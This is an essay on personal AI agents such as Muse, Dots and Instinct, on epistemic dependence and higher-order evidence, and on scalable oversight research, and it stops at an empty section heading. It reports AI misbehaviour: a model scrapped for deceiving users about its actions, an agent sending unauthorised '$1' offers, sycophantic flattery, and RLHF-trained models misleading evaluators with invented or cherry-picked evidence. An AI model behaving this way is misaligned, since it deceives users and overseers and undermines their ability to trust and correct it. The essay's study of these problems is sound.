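# Relying on a Personal AI Agent Whose Conclusions You Cannot Follow, and What Overseeing It Could Mean

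## Personal agents and conclusions that can be checked only in part

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one user over time, with access to that user's records and accounts. The main difference from a chatbot is that an agent carries out tasks. In an example from Bhatia's *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (2026), a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent finds the relevant information, writes the email and sends it. To work this way, an agent has to read much of what its user has written, received and paid for, and it keeps some of what it reads. In time it may have a fuller record of the user's decisions than the user remembers, and it can draw conclusions from that record.

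A user can check some of her personal agent's conclusions in a minute. She can check others only in part, because the evidence is scattered through thousands of messages or because she cannot reconstruct how the agent weighed it. Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for believing something on grounds that someone else holds. AI researchers study how a weaker judge can evaluate the work of a more capable system, a problem they call "scalable oversight". Both problems arise when a user must decide whether to act on a conclusion that her agent drew from her own records.

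### What the consumer agents of 2026 can read and do

Three products drew most of the attention in the autumn of 2026: Muse from Meta, Dots from OpenAI, and Instinct from Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco startup.

Meta opened Muse to users in the United States on 8 September, as Schenck reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026), and to adults in the United Kingdom in November. The user chooses what to connect, and Muse is more useful with more access. The Week's *Muse* quotes a New York Times reviewer, Eli Tan, who gave the agent access to bank accounts, Gmail, Google Docs and several booking services to get the most out of it. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes the controls. A user can let Muse read email but not send it, and must approve every purchase. A separate security agent, which Schenck calls Sentinel, checks Muse's actions against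 the permissions the user has granted. Muse keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do, and the user can read and edit what it remembers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse continues longer tasks after the user closes the app and makes suggestions based on details the user mentioned only once.

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September. Each agent, called a dot, runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post, says that a dot will learn the user's preferences, way of thinking and standards of work as the two work together. On 2 December the company extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing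 that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help pages on "proactive research", in which a dot reads the sources its user has connected and saves private notes without being asked. In this mode, its research tools cannot directly message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. As of 30 September, users could not view or edit the individual memories a dot had saved, but they could delete all of them by resetting it.

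Instinct has the widest reach of the three and, at least in its early form, gave the user the least to look at. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* describes an invitation-only service that connects to email, messages, screen, audio and location, and that the user contacts by text message or phone call. One user reported receiving a summary of recent emails some hours after disconnecting the Google account they came from. The columnist Nicole Nguyen, who tested all three agents for the Wall Street Journal, found that Instinct's browser has no live view and that she could not take it over, as she recounts in Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*

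Nearly all of the controls on these products govern access and action, such as which accounts the agent may open, what it may send, and when it must stop and ask. An agent can reach a conclusion without triggering any of them. A dot in read-only mode cannot buy anything or write to anyone, but it can still read and take notes, which is all it needs to form a judgement about its user. Meta's check-up list for Muse users ends with "Check its output." That instruction is clear enough for a shopping basket, but much less clear for a judgement based on years of somebody's mail.

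### Epistemic dependence

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the standard account of the general problem in a 1985 paper, *Epistemic Dependence*. He considers an expert who has looked into a claim and has good reasons to believe it, and a layperson who has not looked into it and might not understand the expert's reasons if she heard them. Hardwig asks whether the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim if she has good reasons to think that the expert does.

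Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe an expert's claim without examining the evidence herself. These reasons are unusual because they are about the expert and add nothing to the case for the claim. A scientist writing up the evidence would not list a layperson's trust in him as part of it. Her reasons can still make it rational for her to believe the claim. This view conflicts with an old ideal of intellectual conduct, expressed in the Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba* (roughly, "take nobody's word for it"). On a strict reading of the motto, she should either examine the evidence or withhold belief.

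Hardwig argues that refusing to depend on experts would leave a person worse informed. Nobody has the time or the ability to investigate everything on which she needs a view. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites him for this point in discussing what would justify trust in AI systems. Someone who believed only what she had verified for herself would have few beliefs, and on most subjects they would be cruder and less well tested than those she could have taken from people who knew better. If she recognises that an expert is better placed to judge but prefers her own judgement anyway, she is choosing the method she has reason to think is more likely to go wrong. Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means declining to think for oneself. Experts have to depend on others too. One of his examples is a physics article with 99 authors,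 none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone.

A person is epistemically dependent when she has good reason to believe something because another party has the grounds for it, but lacks those grounds herself. To have good reason, Hardwig's layperson needs some basis for thinking that the expert is competent and honest. If that basis is poor, her belief is poorly supported, however good the expert's evidence may be.

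Hardwig's argument may not apply to software, because an AI agent may not have reasons for anything. Marchal and colleagues note that some scholars deny that AI systems hold justified beliefs in the way people do, but they think a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it reliably tracks it. If they are right, Hardwig's argument still holds when the expert's "good reasons" are replaced by a process that usually gets such matters right, using evidence the user does not have. A critic could object that the user is merely relying on an instrument. This disagreement probably matters less to the user than to philosophers, since either way she needs a reason to think the agent is reliable at this particular task.

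Three other conditions resemble dependence, and the differences matter later.

A person is ignorant about a question when she has no grounds for an answer and no good reason to think that somebody else has them. Someone who has no idea what her boiler will cost to replace is ignorant in this sense. If a competent engineer has inspected the boiler and given her a figure, she is instead depending on the engineer, and she may reasonably budget on the figure.

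When a user relies on an agent merely for convenience, she could find the grounds for its conclusions herself but would rather not spend the time. Chris Franco, an entrepreneur who appears in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, had his agents search his Gmail inbox for receipts and sort them into a spreadsheet, a job he thought would have taken him hours. In ten minutes the agent found several subscriptions he was not using. Franco can open any of those receipts to see the charge, he knows whether he uses the service, and he can go back to doing the job himself whenever he likes.

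A calculator is a harder comparison, because many people who rely on one could not do the same sum by hand. But the question a calculator answers has a fixed meaning, and any other calculator will give the same answer. Users can often check the answer easily, for example by multiplying a square root by itself. Millions of people have also, in effect, been testing calculators for decades on the same kind of question. An agent that judges which of a user's past decisions resemble her present one has no agreed definition of "resemble" to work from. A second agent might well return a different list, and the user has no similar way to check which list is right.

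### Claims about the world, about the agent's work and about the user

How much a user depends on her agent varies with what it tells her. Even within one conversation, the agent can make claims that require very different kinds of checking.

Some of an agent's claims are about the world, such as that a television is $300 cheaper, a flight leaves at 9:40, or a lease forbids subletting. The user can usually check these against the thing itself or a source independent of the agent, for example by opening the shop's page or reading the clause. Checking may take expertise, since a lease can be hard to read, and some claims, especially forecasts, can't be checked until it is too late to be useful. But the evidence is public, or at least outside the agent, and other people can examine it too.

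Other claims are about what the agent did, such as that it sent the refund request or read every message from the landlord. The user can look in her sent folder or ask the recipient. With Muse, she can also watch the agent as it uses the web. Another option is to read a log, which is evidence independent of the model if the surrounding software keeps it automatically. A summary that the model writes is just another claim she would need to check. Matt Fredrikson, a computer engineering expert at Carnegie Mellon, recommends in the CBS News article that users ask the agent for a plain-language account of how it completed a task. This is a sensible way to find out roughly what happened, but it does not reliably catch a false account. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by Platformer, says that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1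 Astra, the intended successor to the model behind Dots, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots uses, is much better aligned.

Even an accurate record of what an agent did can leave out why it did it. Nguyen describes how James Frakes, who sells vacant land, had a Muse agent answer buyers' enquiries. He had allowed it to follow up on conversations that had gone quiet and told it to flag any offers or negotiations. One night it messaged a dozen buyers "$1" for properties that typically cost between $20,000 and $100,000. It was soon clear what the agent had sent, but not why. The closest thing to an explanation came from Meta, whose spokeswoman pointed Nguyen to a similar case and called it a "display error" that put incorrect characters into outgoing messages.

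An agent may also make claims about its user. Some are simple stored facts, such as that she eats no meat or prefers morning flights, and she can confirm or correct these at once if the product shows them to her. Claims about how she thinks are harder to check, and the design is likely to produce them, since OpenAI advertises that a dot learns its user's way of thinking. Suppose an agent concludes that its user gives in too quickly when she negotiates. She can consult her memory, reread any messages the agent cites and ask people who know her, but none of these shows her the fact directly, as the shop's page did for the television. If the claim is that her judgement is faulty, she also has to use that judgement to assess it. She can delete the entry if the product allows it, but that only replaces the agent's opinion with her own.

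### Ruth and the fourteen decisions

In a fictional case, Ruth plans to buy into a friend's business. Her personal agent has access to her mail, notes and accounts, and holds records of 200 of her past decisions. While helping her prepare the purchase, it tells her that she underestimates the costs of plans that friends propose, and cites 14 decisions as evidence.

Ruth opens the 14 cases. In each one she finds a message from a friend suggesting the plan, a note with her estimate of the cost, and payments that add up to more than the estimate. The agent hasn't invented or misquoted anything, but she cannot follow how it chose these 14 from the 200, or how it weighed them. It may have counted a former colleague as a friend. It may have given an overrun of a few pounds as much weight as one that emptied her savings, or almost no weight. If she asks, the agent will write her an explanation,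 but that will be another claim about its own work.

The agent's one sentence to Ruth rests on claims of every kind described above. The cost of the 14 plans is a fact about the world, and she has now confirmed it. The sentence also rests on a claim about what the agent did, which is that it went through all 200 decisions and held them to a single standard. A log might record that it opened the files, but that would not establish how it assessed them. The claim that Ruth tends to underestimate is about her, and it is the only one that bears directly on the purchase.

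Ruth relies on the agent to read the records only for convenience. If a decision takes her twenty minutes to review, the 14 took her a little under five hours and all 200 would take about 67, and people have spent as long on smaller investments. But reviewing every decision herself would not let her check how the agent weighed them. After 67 hours she would have her own opinion about her 200 decisions, but she still would not know how the agent had reached its opinion. If the two differed, she would need some further reason to prefer one of them. For that part of the conclusion, she has to depend on the agent or do without it.

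When Ruth opened the 14 records, she made a partial check, which tests some of the claims or steps behind a conclusion but not everything it depends on. Looking up the television's price, by contrast, tests everything that claim depends on. A partial check can be well worth making. If three of the 14 records had described something else, Ruth would have had good reason to disregard the agent's warning. All 14 were accurate, which is harder to interpret because the conclusion could still be wrong.

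She still has to decide what to do with the agent's conclusion. If the agent is right and she ignores it, she will put money into a business that will cost her more than she expects. If it is wrong and she listens, she may turn down a sound investment and perhaps insult a friend. The approval settings don't help her, because the agent is not asking permission to act.

Ruth has three options, and she can combine them. She can limit the agent to work whose results she can check, such as listing what past plans cost without judging how she estimates. She can delegate trust, accepting the conclusion because of what she knows about the agent, such as how often it has been right before, without examining the conclusion itself. Or she can verify by proxy, having an accountant or a second AI system check what she cannot.

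## When the agent's conclusion is about the user's own reasoning

If Ruth responds to her agent's warning by rechecking her estimate for this purchase, she will be relying on the same judgement the agent has questioned.

Philosophers discuss cases like Ruth's under the heading of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the question they were considering. The agent's remark is evidence about how Ruth estimates costs, whereas a bill from the friend's business is evidence about what the purchase will cost. Philosophers disagree about how much such a remark should change what she believes about the purchase.

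### The pilot in thin air

The standard example goes back to the philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version in which a pilot called Aisha is flying an unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She calculates from her gauges and maps that she does. She is right, and the readings strongly support her answer. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the person still feels clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

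Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it would still be reckless of her to head out over the Pacific. Many epistemologists conclude that she should become much less confident, perhaps no more than 50% sure. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes a similar case from Christensen, in which someone solves a logic puzzle and then hears from a classmate that her coffee contained a drug. The drug impairs logical ability without the person noticing, and only half of the people who take it solve the puzzle correctly.

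Most evidence against a belief doesn't call the person's own reasoning into question. Someone who sees a red wall and then learns that a red light is shining on it loses her reason to think the wall is red, but she can still see that she responded sensibly to how it looked. But Aisha has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion. The warning also applies only to her. A colleague on the ground with the same readings could still trust the same calculation, just as an accountant who costed Ruth's purchase from scratch would have no reason to worry about Ruth's habits.

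Ruth has one advantage over Aisha, because the agent's warning is about errors in one direction. The agent claims that her estimates come out too low, so if she had already decided that the business was too expensive, the warning would have made her more confident. Hypoxia would cast doubt on Aisha's answer whether she had concluded that the fuel was sufficient or not. Ruth could also add a margin to her figure instead of redoing the reasoning, though she would need some idea of how large the margin should be.

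### The independence principle and its critics

Aisha could grant that people at this altitude are often impaired but insist that she must be an exception, because the gauges show that she has enough fuel and that is the answer she reached. This argument is circular, since it relies on her calculation to show that the calculation can be trusted. To rule out such arguments, Christensen, Elga and others defend an independence principle, under which I should set my reasoning aside when judging whether to trust it.

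Elga's formulation, which he wrote for disagreements between advisers, makes the principle easier to apply. A person should ask what chance she would have given herself, before working through the question, of getting it right in circumstances like these. The circumstances can include how much coffee she has had and whether the problem invites a mistake she is prone to make. Ruth may therefore consider how rushed she was, who proposed the plan and how her earlier estimates turned out, but not the fact that her figures look right to her.

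Christensen (2010), in *Higher Order Evidence*, accepts a drawback of the principle, which is that the most rational response to evidence of one's own malfunction can violate some epistemic ideal. Suppose Aisha's readings logically guarantee that she has enough fuel. Learning her altitude does not remove the guarantee, so if she suspends judgement, she declines to believe something her evidence entails.

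Thomas Kelly objects that it is irrational to ignore evidence, and that independence makes rationality too easy to achieve. A pilot could get the calculation completely wrong, lower her confidence on learning her altitude, and end up exactly as confident as a competent pilot would be, and her mistakes would no longer count against her. Christensen replies that even if the two pilots finish with the same confidence, the one who did every step properly has been more rational.

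Michael Titelbaum gives a different argument in defense of sound reasoning. He assumes that it is irrational to hold a belief while judging that one's evidence does not support it, a condition philosophers call epistemic akrasia. If Aisha's readings support her conclusion, rationality requires her to believe it. She could not also rationally believe that the readings fail to support it, because holding both beliefs would be akratic. In Titelbaum's phrase, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". On this view, a misleading warning does not make it rational for someone who has reasoned well to think that she has reasoned badly.

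The usual reply is that this makes dogmatism rational. A pilot would be irresponsible to take off for Hawaii with a plane full of passengers after learning that there was an even chance she had miscalculated. Kelly has answered that dogmatism in such cases is not inherently irrational, although his later work takes the more moderate view that a person should weigh all her evidence, including the evidence about herself. The best argument for his side is that a pilot who calculated correctly has evidence that settles the matter, and it seems odd to treat her as if she had only a statistic about other pilots.

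But she cannot tell that she is that pilot, because hypoxia leaves a pilot who miscalculated feeling just as sure. Kelly and Titelbaum may be right about what Aisha's evidence supports, but a person will follow the advice "trust your reasoning if it is sound" in the same way whether or not her reasoning is sound. The independence principle is more useful to somebody who has to decide whether to fly or buy into a business.

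Some philosophers hold that Aisha should both stay confident about the fuel and believe that her reasoning is probably unreliable. Sophie Horowitz points out that if this happened repeatedly, Aisha could score her reliability against her own conclusions, find that she had been right every time, and decide that she was never impaired. The user of a personal agent can easily do the same thing. Each time the agent flags a decision, she looks at it again, judges it sound and counts a false alarm. After twenty flags she has a record showing that the agent is nearly always wrong, but every entry depends on the judgement that the agent had questioned.

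Independence can also go too far, because if Ruth had to set aside all her judgement, she would have none left to assess the agent with. Christensen and Katia Vavova therefore distinguish two versions of the principle. One requires people to revise a belief whenever they lack independent reason to trust themselves, which quickly leads to scepticism about nearly everything. The other requires them to revise it only to the extent that they have independent reason to think they are mistaken. Under this milder version, criticism from an agent Ruth knew nothing about would require her to revise her belief very little. How much she should revise it depends on how often the agent is right.

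### What a flag is worth, and what a recheck adds

Suppose that 20% of a user's decisions contain a certain kind of error, and that her agent flags 80% of the decisions that contain it and 10% of the sound ones. Any agent that criticises its user has some pair of rates like these. Out of 200 decisions, 40 contain the error, and the agent flags 32 of them. It also flags 16 of the 160 sound decisions. Of the 48 flagged decisions, 32 contain the error, so a flagged decision has about a 67% chance of containing it.

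Most people would now look at the decision again. If the user's recheck catches half of real errors and gives a false alarm on 10% of sound decisions, she will find nothing wrong in 16 of the 32 flawed decisions and about 14 of the 16 sound ones. Of the roughly 30 decisions that pass her recheck, 16 are flawed, so even when she finds nothing wrong, there is a 53% chance that she made the mistake.

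The agent may also be right that her judgement fails on this kind of decision. Suppose her recheck then catches only 10% of real errors. It will find no error in 90% of the flawed decisions and 90% of the sound ones, so finding no error doesn't help her tell them apart, and the chance of error stays at 67%.

| Share of real errors the recheck catches | Chance of error if she finds nothing | Chance of error if she finds a mistake |
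|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 95% |
| 50% | 53% | 91% |
| 10% | 67% | 67% |

After the flag, the odds of error are 2 to 1. If the recheck catches a share *c* of real errors and gives false alarms on a share *f* of sound decisions, a clean result multiplies those odds by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*). When *c* equals *f*, the multiplier is 1, so the recheck leaves the odds unchanged, however long it took.

The value of the recheck thus depends on the ability in dispute. The user does not know which row of the table describes her. If she thinks it equally likely that she catches half of these errors or a tenth of them, a clean recheck leaves the chance of error at 61%. To lower that towards 53% or 18%, she needs some other reason to believe that her rechecks work, as the independence principle requires, such as a past occasion on which she caught an error of this kind before the bills arrived. She cannot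 use the fact that she found nothing this time, because she would probably have found nothing in either case.

The calculation assumes that the errors the agent flags are no easier for the user to spot than the ones it misses. If the agent flags mainly blatant errors, which the user would also notice on a second look, then rechecking and finding no error should reassure her more than these figures imply.

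### Flattery and the value of approval

An agent's rates also depend on how its developer trained it, and users tend to like agreement. Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to excessively agree with, flatter or validate its user.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 families. For each model, they took the replies that picked a side and calculated the share that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Across the prompts, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

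The prompts came from three collections. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was on average 48% higher than that of human respondents, who endorsed 39% of the actions. Another 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The remaining 6,560 prompts described harmful or dishonest conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work, and the models endorsed the conduct in 47% of them.

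Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, over eight turns, with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or critical. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where people who read the affirming reply felt 62% and 43% more in the right.

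Participants also rated the flattering replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI thought less of the advice than those who were told it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. Many participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair".

These experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap between the groups may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, nobody outside the dispute had judged who was at fault, and some participants may well have been right. The models are also at least a generation older than those that run personal agents now. The Reddit posts provide the strongest evidence here, because the models approved of people whom an independent group had judged to be wrong.

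Flattery makes an agent's approval nearly worthless but does much less damage to its criticism. Suppose a flattering agent flags only 30% of errors and 5% of sound decisions. Of the same 200 decisions, it flags 12 that contain the error and 8 that do not, so a flagged decision still has a 60% chance of containing the error. It approves the other 180, of which 28 contain the error, so its approval lowers the chance of error only from 20% to 16%. Approval from the more candid agent described earlier would lower it to 5%.

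Ruth's agent criticised her, so she cannot dismiss its warning as flattery. She has more reason to doubt the parts of her plan that it did not comment on.

Personal agents may be especially prone to flattery because they keep a profile of the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history. Giving the model a memory profile drawn from a student's conversations increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

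A larger test came from Meta, which makes one of these agents. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The users were synthetic and each model gave a single reply, so the figure may not apply to an agent that has worked for somebody for a year.

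Bhattacharjee and colleagues also complicate the common explanation that models flatter because human raters reward it. In three sets of human ratings, people preferred the more validating reply only slightly more often, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate. In the one set with enough examples of users' unsupported claims about themselves, raters leaned towards the less validating reply to those claims. People may want flattery less when comparing two answers for a researcher than when talking about their own quarrel.

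Developers can train a model to push back on users, but *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes one such training method, warns that the model may start to criticise users who did nothing wrong. Suppose 20% of a user's decisions were errors. If an agent flagged 80% of those errors but also 40% of the sound decisions, a flagged decision would have only a 33% chance of being an error.

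| Agent | Errors flagged | Sound decisions flagged | Chance of error after a flag | Chance of error after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Flattering | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Over-critical | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |

A user can't tell from a single verdict which of these agents produced it. She can get some indication by using a method from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which asks a model each question twice, once with a user's mistaken opinion attached and once without. If the answer is closer to the opinion when it is attached, the opinion influenced the answer. Ruth could ask about her estimate without mentioning that she is pleased with it. This is harder with an agent that reads her mail, because she may already have told the friend there how pleased she is.

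Knowing that agents flatter may not protect the user. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 Stanford experiment in which a computer praised people for their play in a guessing game. Those who knew the praise had nothing to do with how they had played still rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback did.

### What people know about themselves, and what models can predict

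Ruth might object that nobody knows her mind better than she does, and for some questions that is true. If she says that she has a headache, or that she wants to own part of a business, her word normally settles it. But how far her estimates tend to miss depends on how past figures compare with past bills, and the notes and bank statements are better evidence of that than her impression of herself.

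People can also be wrong about what influenced a particular decision. Requarth recounts a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the false prices shifted their valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted the price had influenced them, while most of the estate agents denied it and pointed to the property's features and their professional judgement. If someone had told those estate agents that they were relying on the asking price, they would have searched their memories and sincerely reported that they were not.

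Ruth still has authority over what her figures were for, which the records may not show. A note that reads "kitchen, £4,000" could be a forecast, a ceiling she hoped to stay under, or the sum she was willing to lose to help a friend. If it was a ceiling, going over it is a failure of discipline and tells her little about her ability to forecast. If she was willing to lose the money, losing it may not have been a failure. An agent that treats every such note as a forecast will find underestimates where there were none, and Ruth is the person best placed to notice the mistake.

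A user would have more reason to believe a model's conclusions about her if models were good at predicting individuals. Researchers test this with "digital twins", models that are given one person's answers to some questions and predict that person's answers to others. People do not always answer the same question the same way, so some studies divide the model's accuracy by how consistently the person answers when asked again two weeks later. A score of 1.0 then means that the model predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

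*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which models working from an interview scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and 0.86 when they also had survey answers. Models that knew only people's demographic details scored 0.74, so much of the accuracy came from demographics. On economic games, which involve choices about money, the score was 0.66. The paper also reports that on Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered about 500 questions each, models matched individuals' answers about 72% of the time, or 0.88 after the adjustment.

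These are respectable scores for prediction, but predicting that Ruth will say yes to a friend does not show that saying yes is a mistake, as her agent claims. To call it a mistake, the agent also needs a standard of good judgement and the actual outcome, and a survey provides neither. The score is also lowest for economic games, the task in that study closest to an investment.

In the same line of research, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaces a person's full survey transcript with a learned summary of which answers bear on a prediction, in what context and in which direction. With a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, this raised exact accuracy from 0.573 to 0.623 in one round of the survey and from 0.558 to 0.626 in another. A version for financial decisions could show Ruth why the agent grouped those 14 together, which she cannot see now. She still would not know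 whether the grouping was right, and even with the summary the model gets more than a third of answers wrong.

### Giving up a certain dollar

People sometimes believe an AI knows them before they have any evidence that it does. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, with 1,305 participants. The participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contains $1. An AI has already predicted her choice, and Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. She does not know the prediction, and her choice cannot change what is in the box.

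Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 45% did so with an AI predictor and 15.3% with a random generator. In another AI group, a chatbot first spent eight turns profiling each participant and ended by announcing that it knew what she would do. In that group 42% took only Box B, so the conversation made no significant difference. Across both experiments, the odds of giving up the certain dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI predictor as with a random device.

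The experiments involved no real prediction. In the first experiment the "AI" predicted the same choice for everyone, and the researchers never told participants how accurate it was. Participants in the second experiment still guessed that it would predict their own choice about 62% of the time. Those who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance of the technology does not explain the result.

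Taking only Box B may be reasonable. Some decision theorists hold that a person should treat her own choice as evidence of what a good predictor has already done, and Naito and Shirado decline to call the behaviour irrational. Even on that view, if the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever choice she makes, taking only Box B yields 3*p* dollars on average and taking both yields 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so Box B alone yields more only when *p* exceeds two thirds. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy was slightly below that, and those who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who kept it did.

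*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that an earlier experiment of this type, published by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in 1992, was not a genuine Newcomb problem. Its participants seem to have believed in the predictor, but they did not have good reason to. The same could be said of Naito and Shirado's experiments. This may be right as a criticism of what the experiments show about decision theory, but the unfounded belief is still relevant to someone in Ruth's position. She would be making the same mistake if she deferred to her agent merely because it seemed to know her.

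Predictions from human experts have this effect too. In stories about a job interview, a data plan and a freelance task, 10.6% of participants gave up the sure benefit when there was no prediction, compared with 26.7% when an AI had predicted their behaviour and 36.6% when a human expert had.

The last experiment repeated the choice over five rounds and showed participants the result each time. In one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Anyone who took only Box B saw the prediction fail and earned nothing. The share who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the fifth. Across both groups, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy hardly changed from an average of about 58%, even though its predictions never depended on anything about them.

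## How scalable oversight research states the problem

AI developers relied on judges in Ruth's position before personal agents existed. To train a language model, a developer typically asks people to rate its answers, and those people can't always tell whether an answer is right. This happens more often as models improve, and a rating from someone who can't check the answer may teach the model the wrong thing.

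*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts an older definition, from 2016, which concerned making good use of limited human oversight. Working longer can solve the problem for a judge who is only short of time, but it may not help one who lacks the ability, just as 67 hours with her records would not show Ruth how her agent weighed them.

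In the usual set-up, a person or a smaller AI model judges a more capable system. Researchers trust the judge to want the right answer, but do not assume that the judge can recognise it or that the system is honest. The judge may use help from that system or from other strong models. The system is then trained on the judge's evaluations, and the method works if this makes the system more reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) states the aim narrowly, as getting better "reward labels" (the scores a model trains on) from a weaker judge. Some researchers work on supervising agents already in use, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), but much of the field is concerned with training.

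### When ratings reward what convinces

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer collects human ratings of a model's answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

Training a model on judges' ratings makes its answers more correct only if the ratings track correctness. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its judges approve 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They approve 66% of its answers overall. If the model then learns to argue so well that they approve 60% of its wrong answers, overall approval rises to 78%. Someone who saw only the ratings would think the model had improved, although it is right no more often than before.

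Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models had learned to mislead their evaluators without anyone intending it. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. After training, evaluators approved the story answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and the programs 14.3 points more often, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong story answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence.

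Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the original code. It had cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model did not have enough text to work out the answer. The reward model never saw the story. A model trained under those conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. But they repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

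In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team say that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The original paper did not explain this, and its results no longer show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The dispute still fits the basic worry about judges who can't check. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues used the newer model but again withheld the text, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Since both the model and its judge lacked the text, that run can't show how much of the failure was due to the judge.

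*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80% but increased several kinds of misleading language. On political questions, for example, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a case in a consumer product, in which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

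Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from a product's users has led deployed systems to mislead people. They doubt only that Wen's experiment shows how far feedback from paid raters has the same effect. A personal agent's developer may use both kinds of feedback, and users like Ruth are poorly placed to rate an agent's claims about their own reasoning.

### Testing judges on questions that experts can answer

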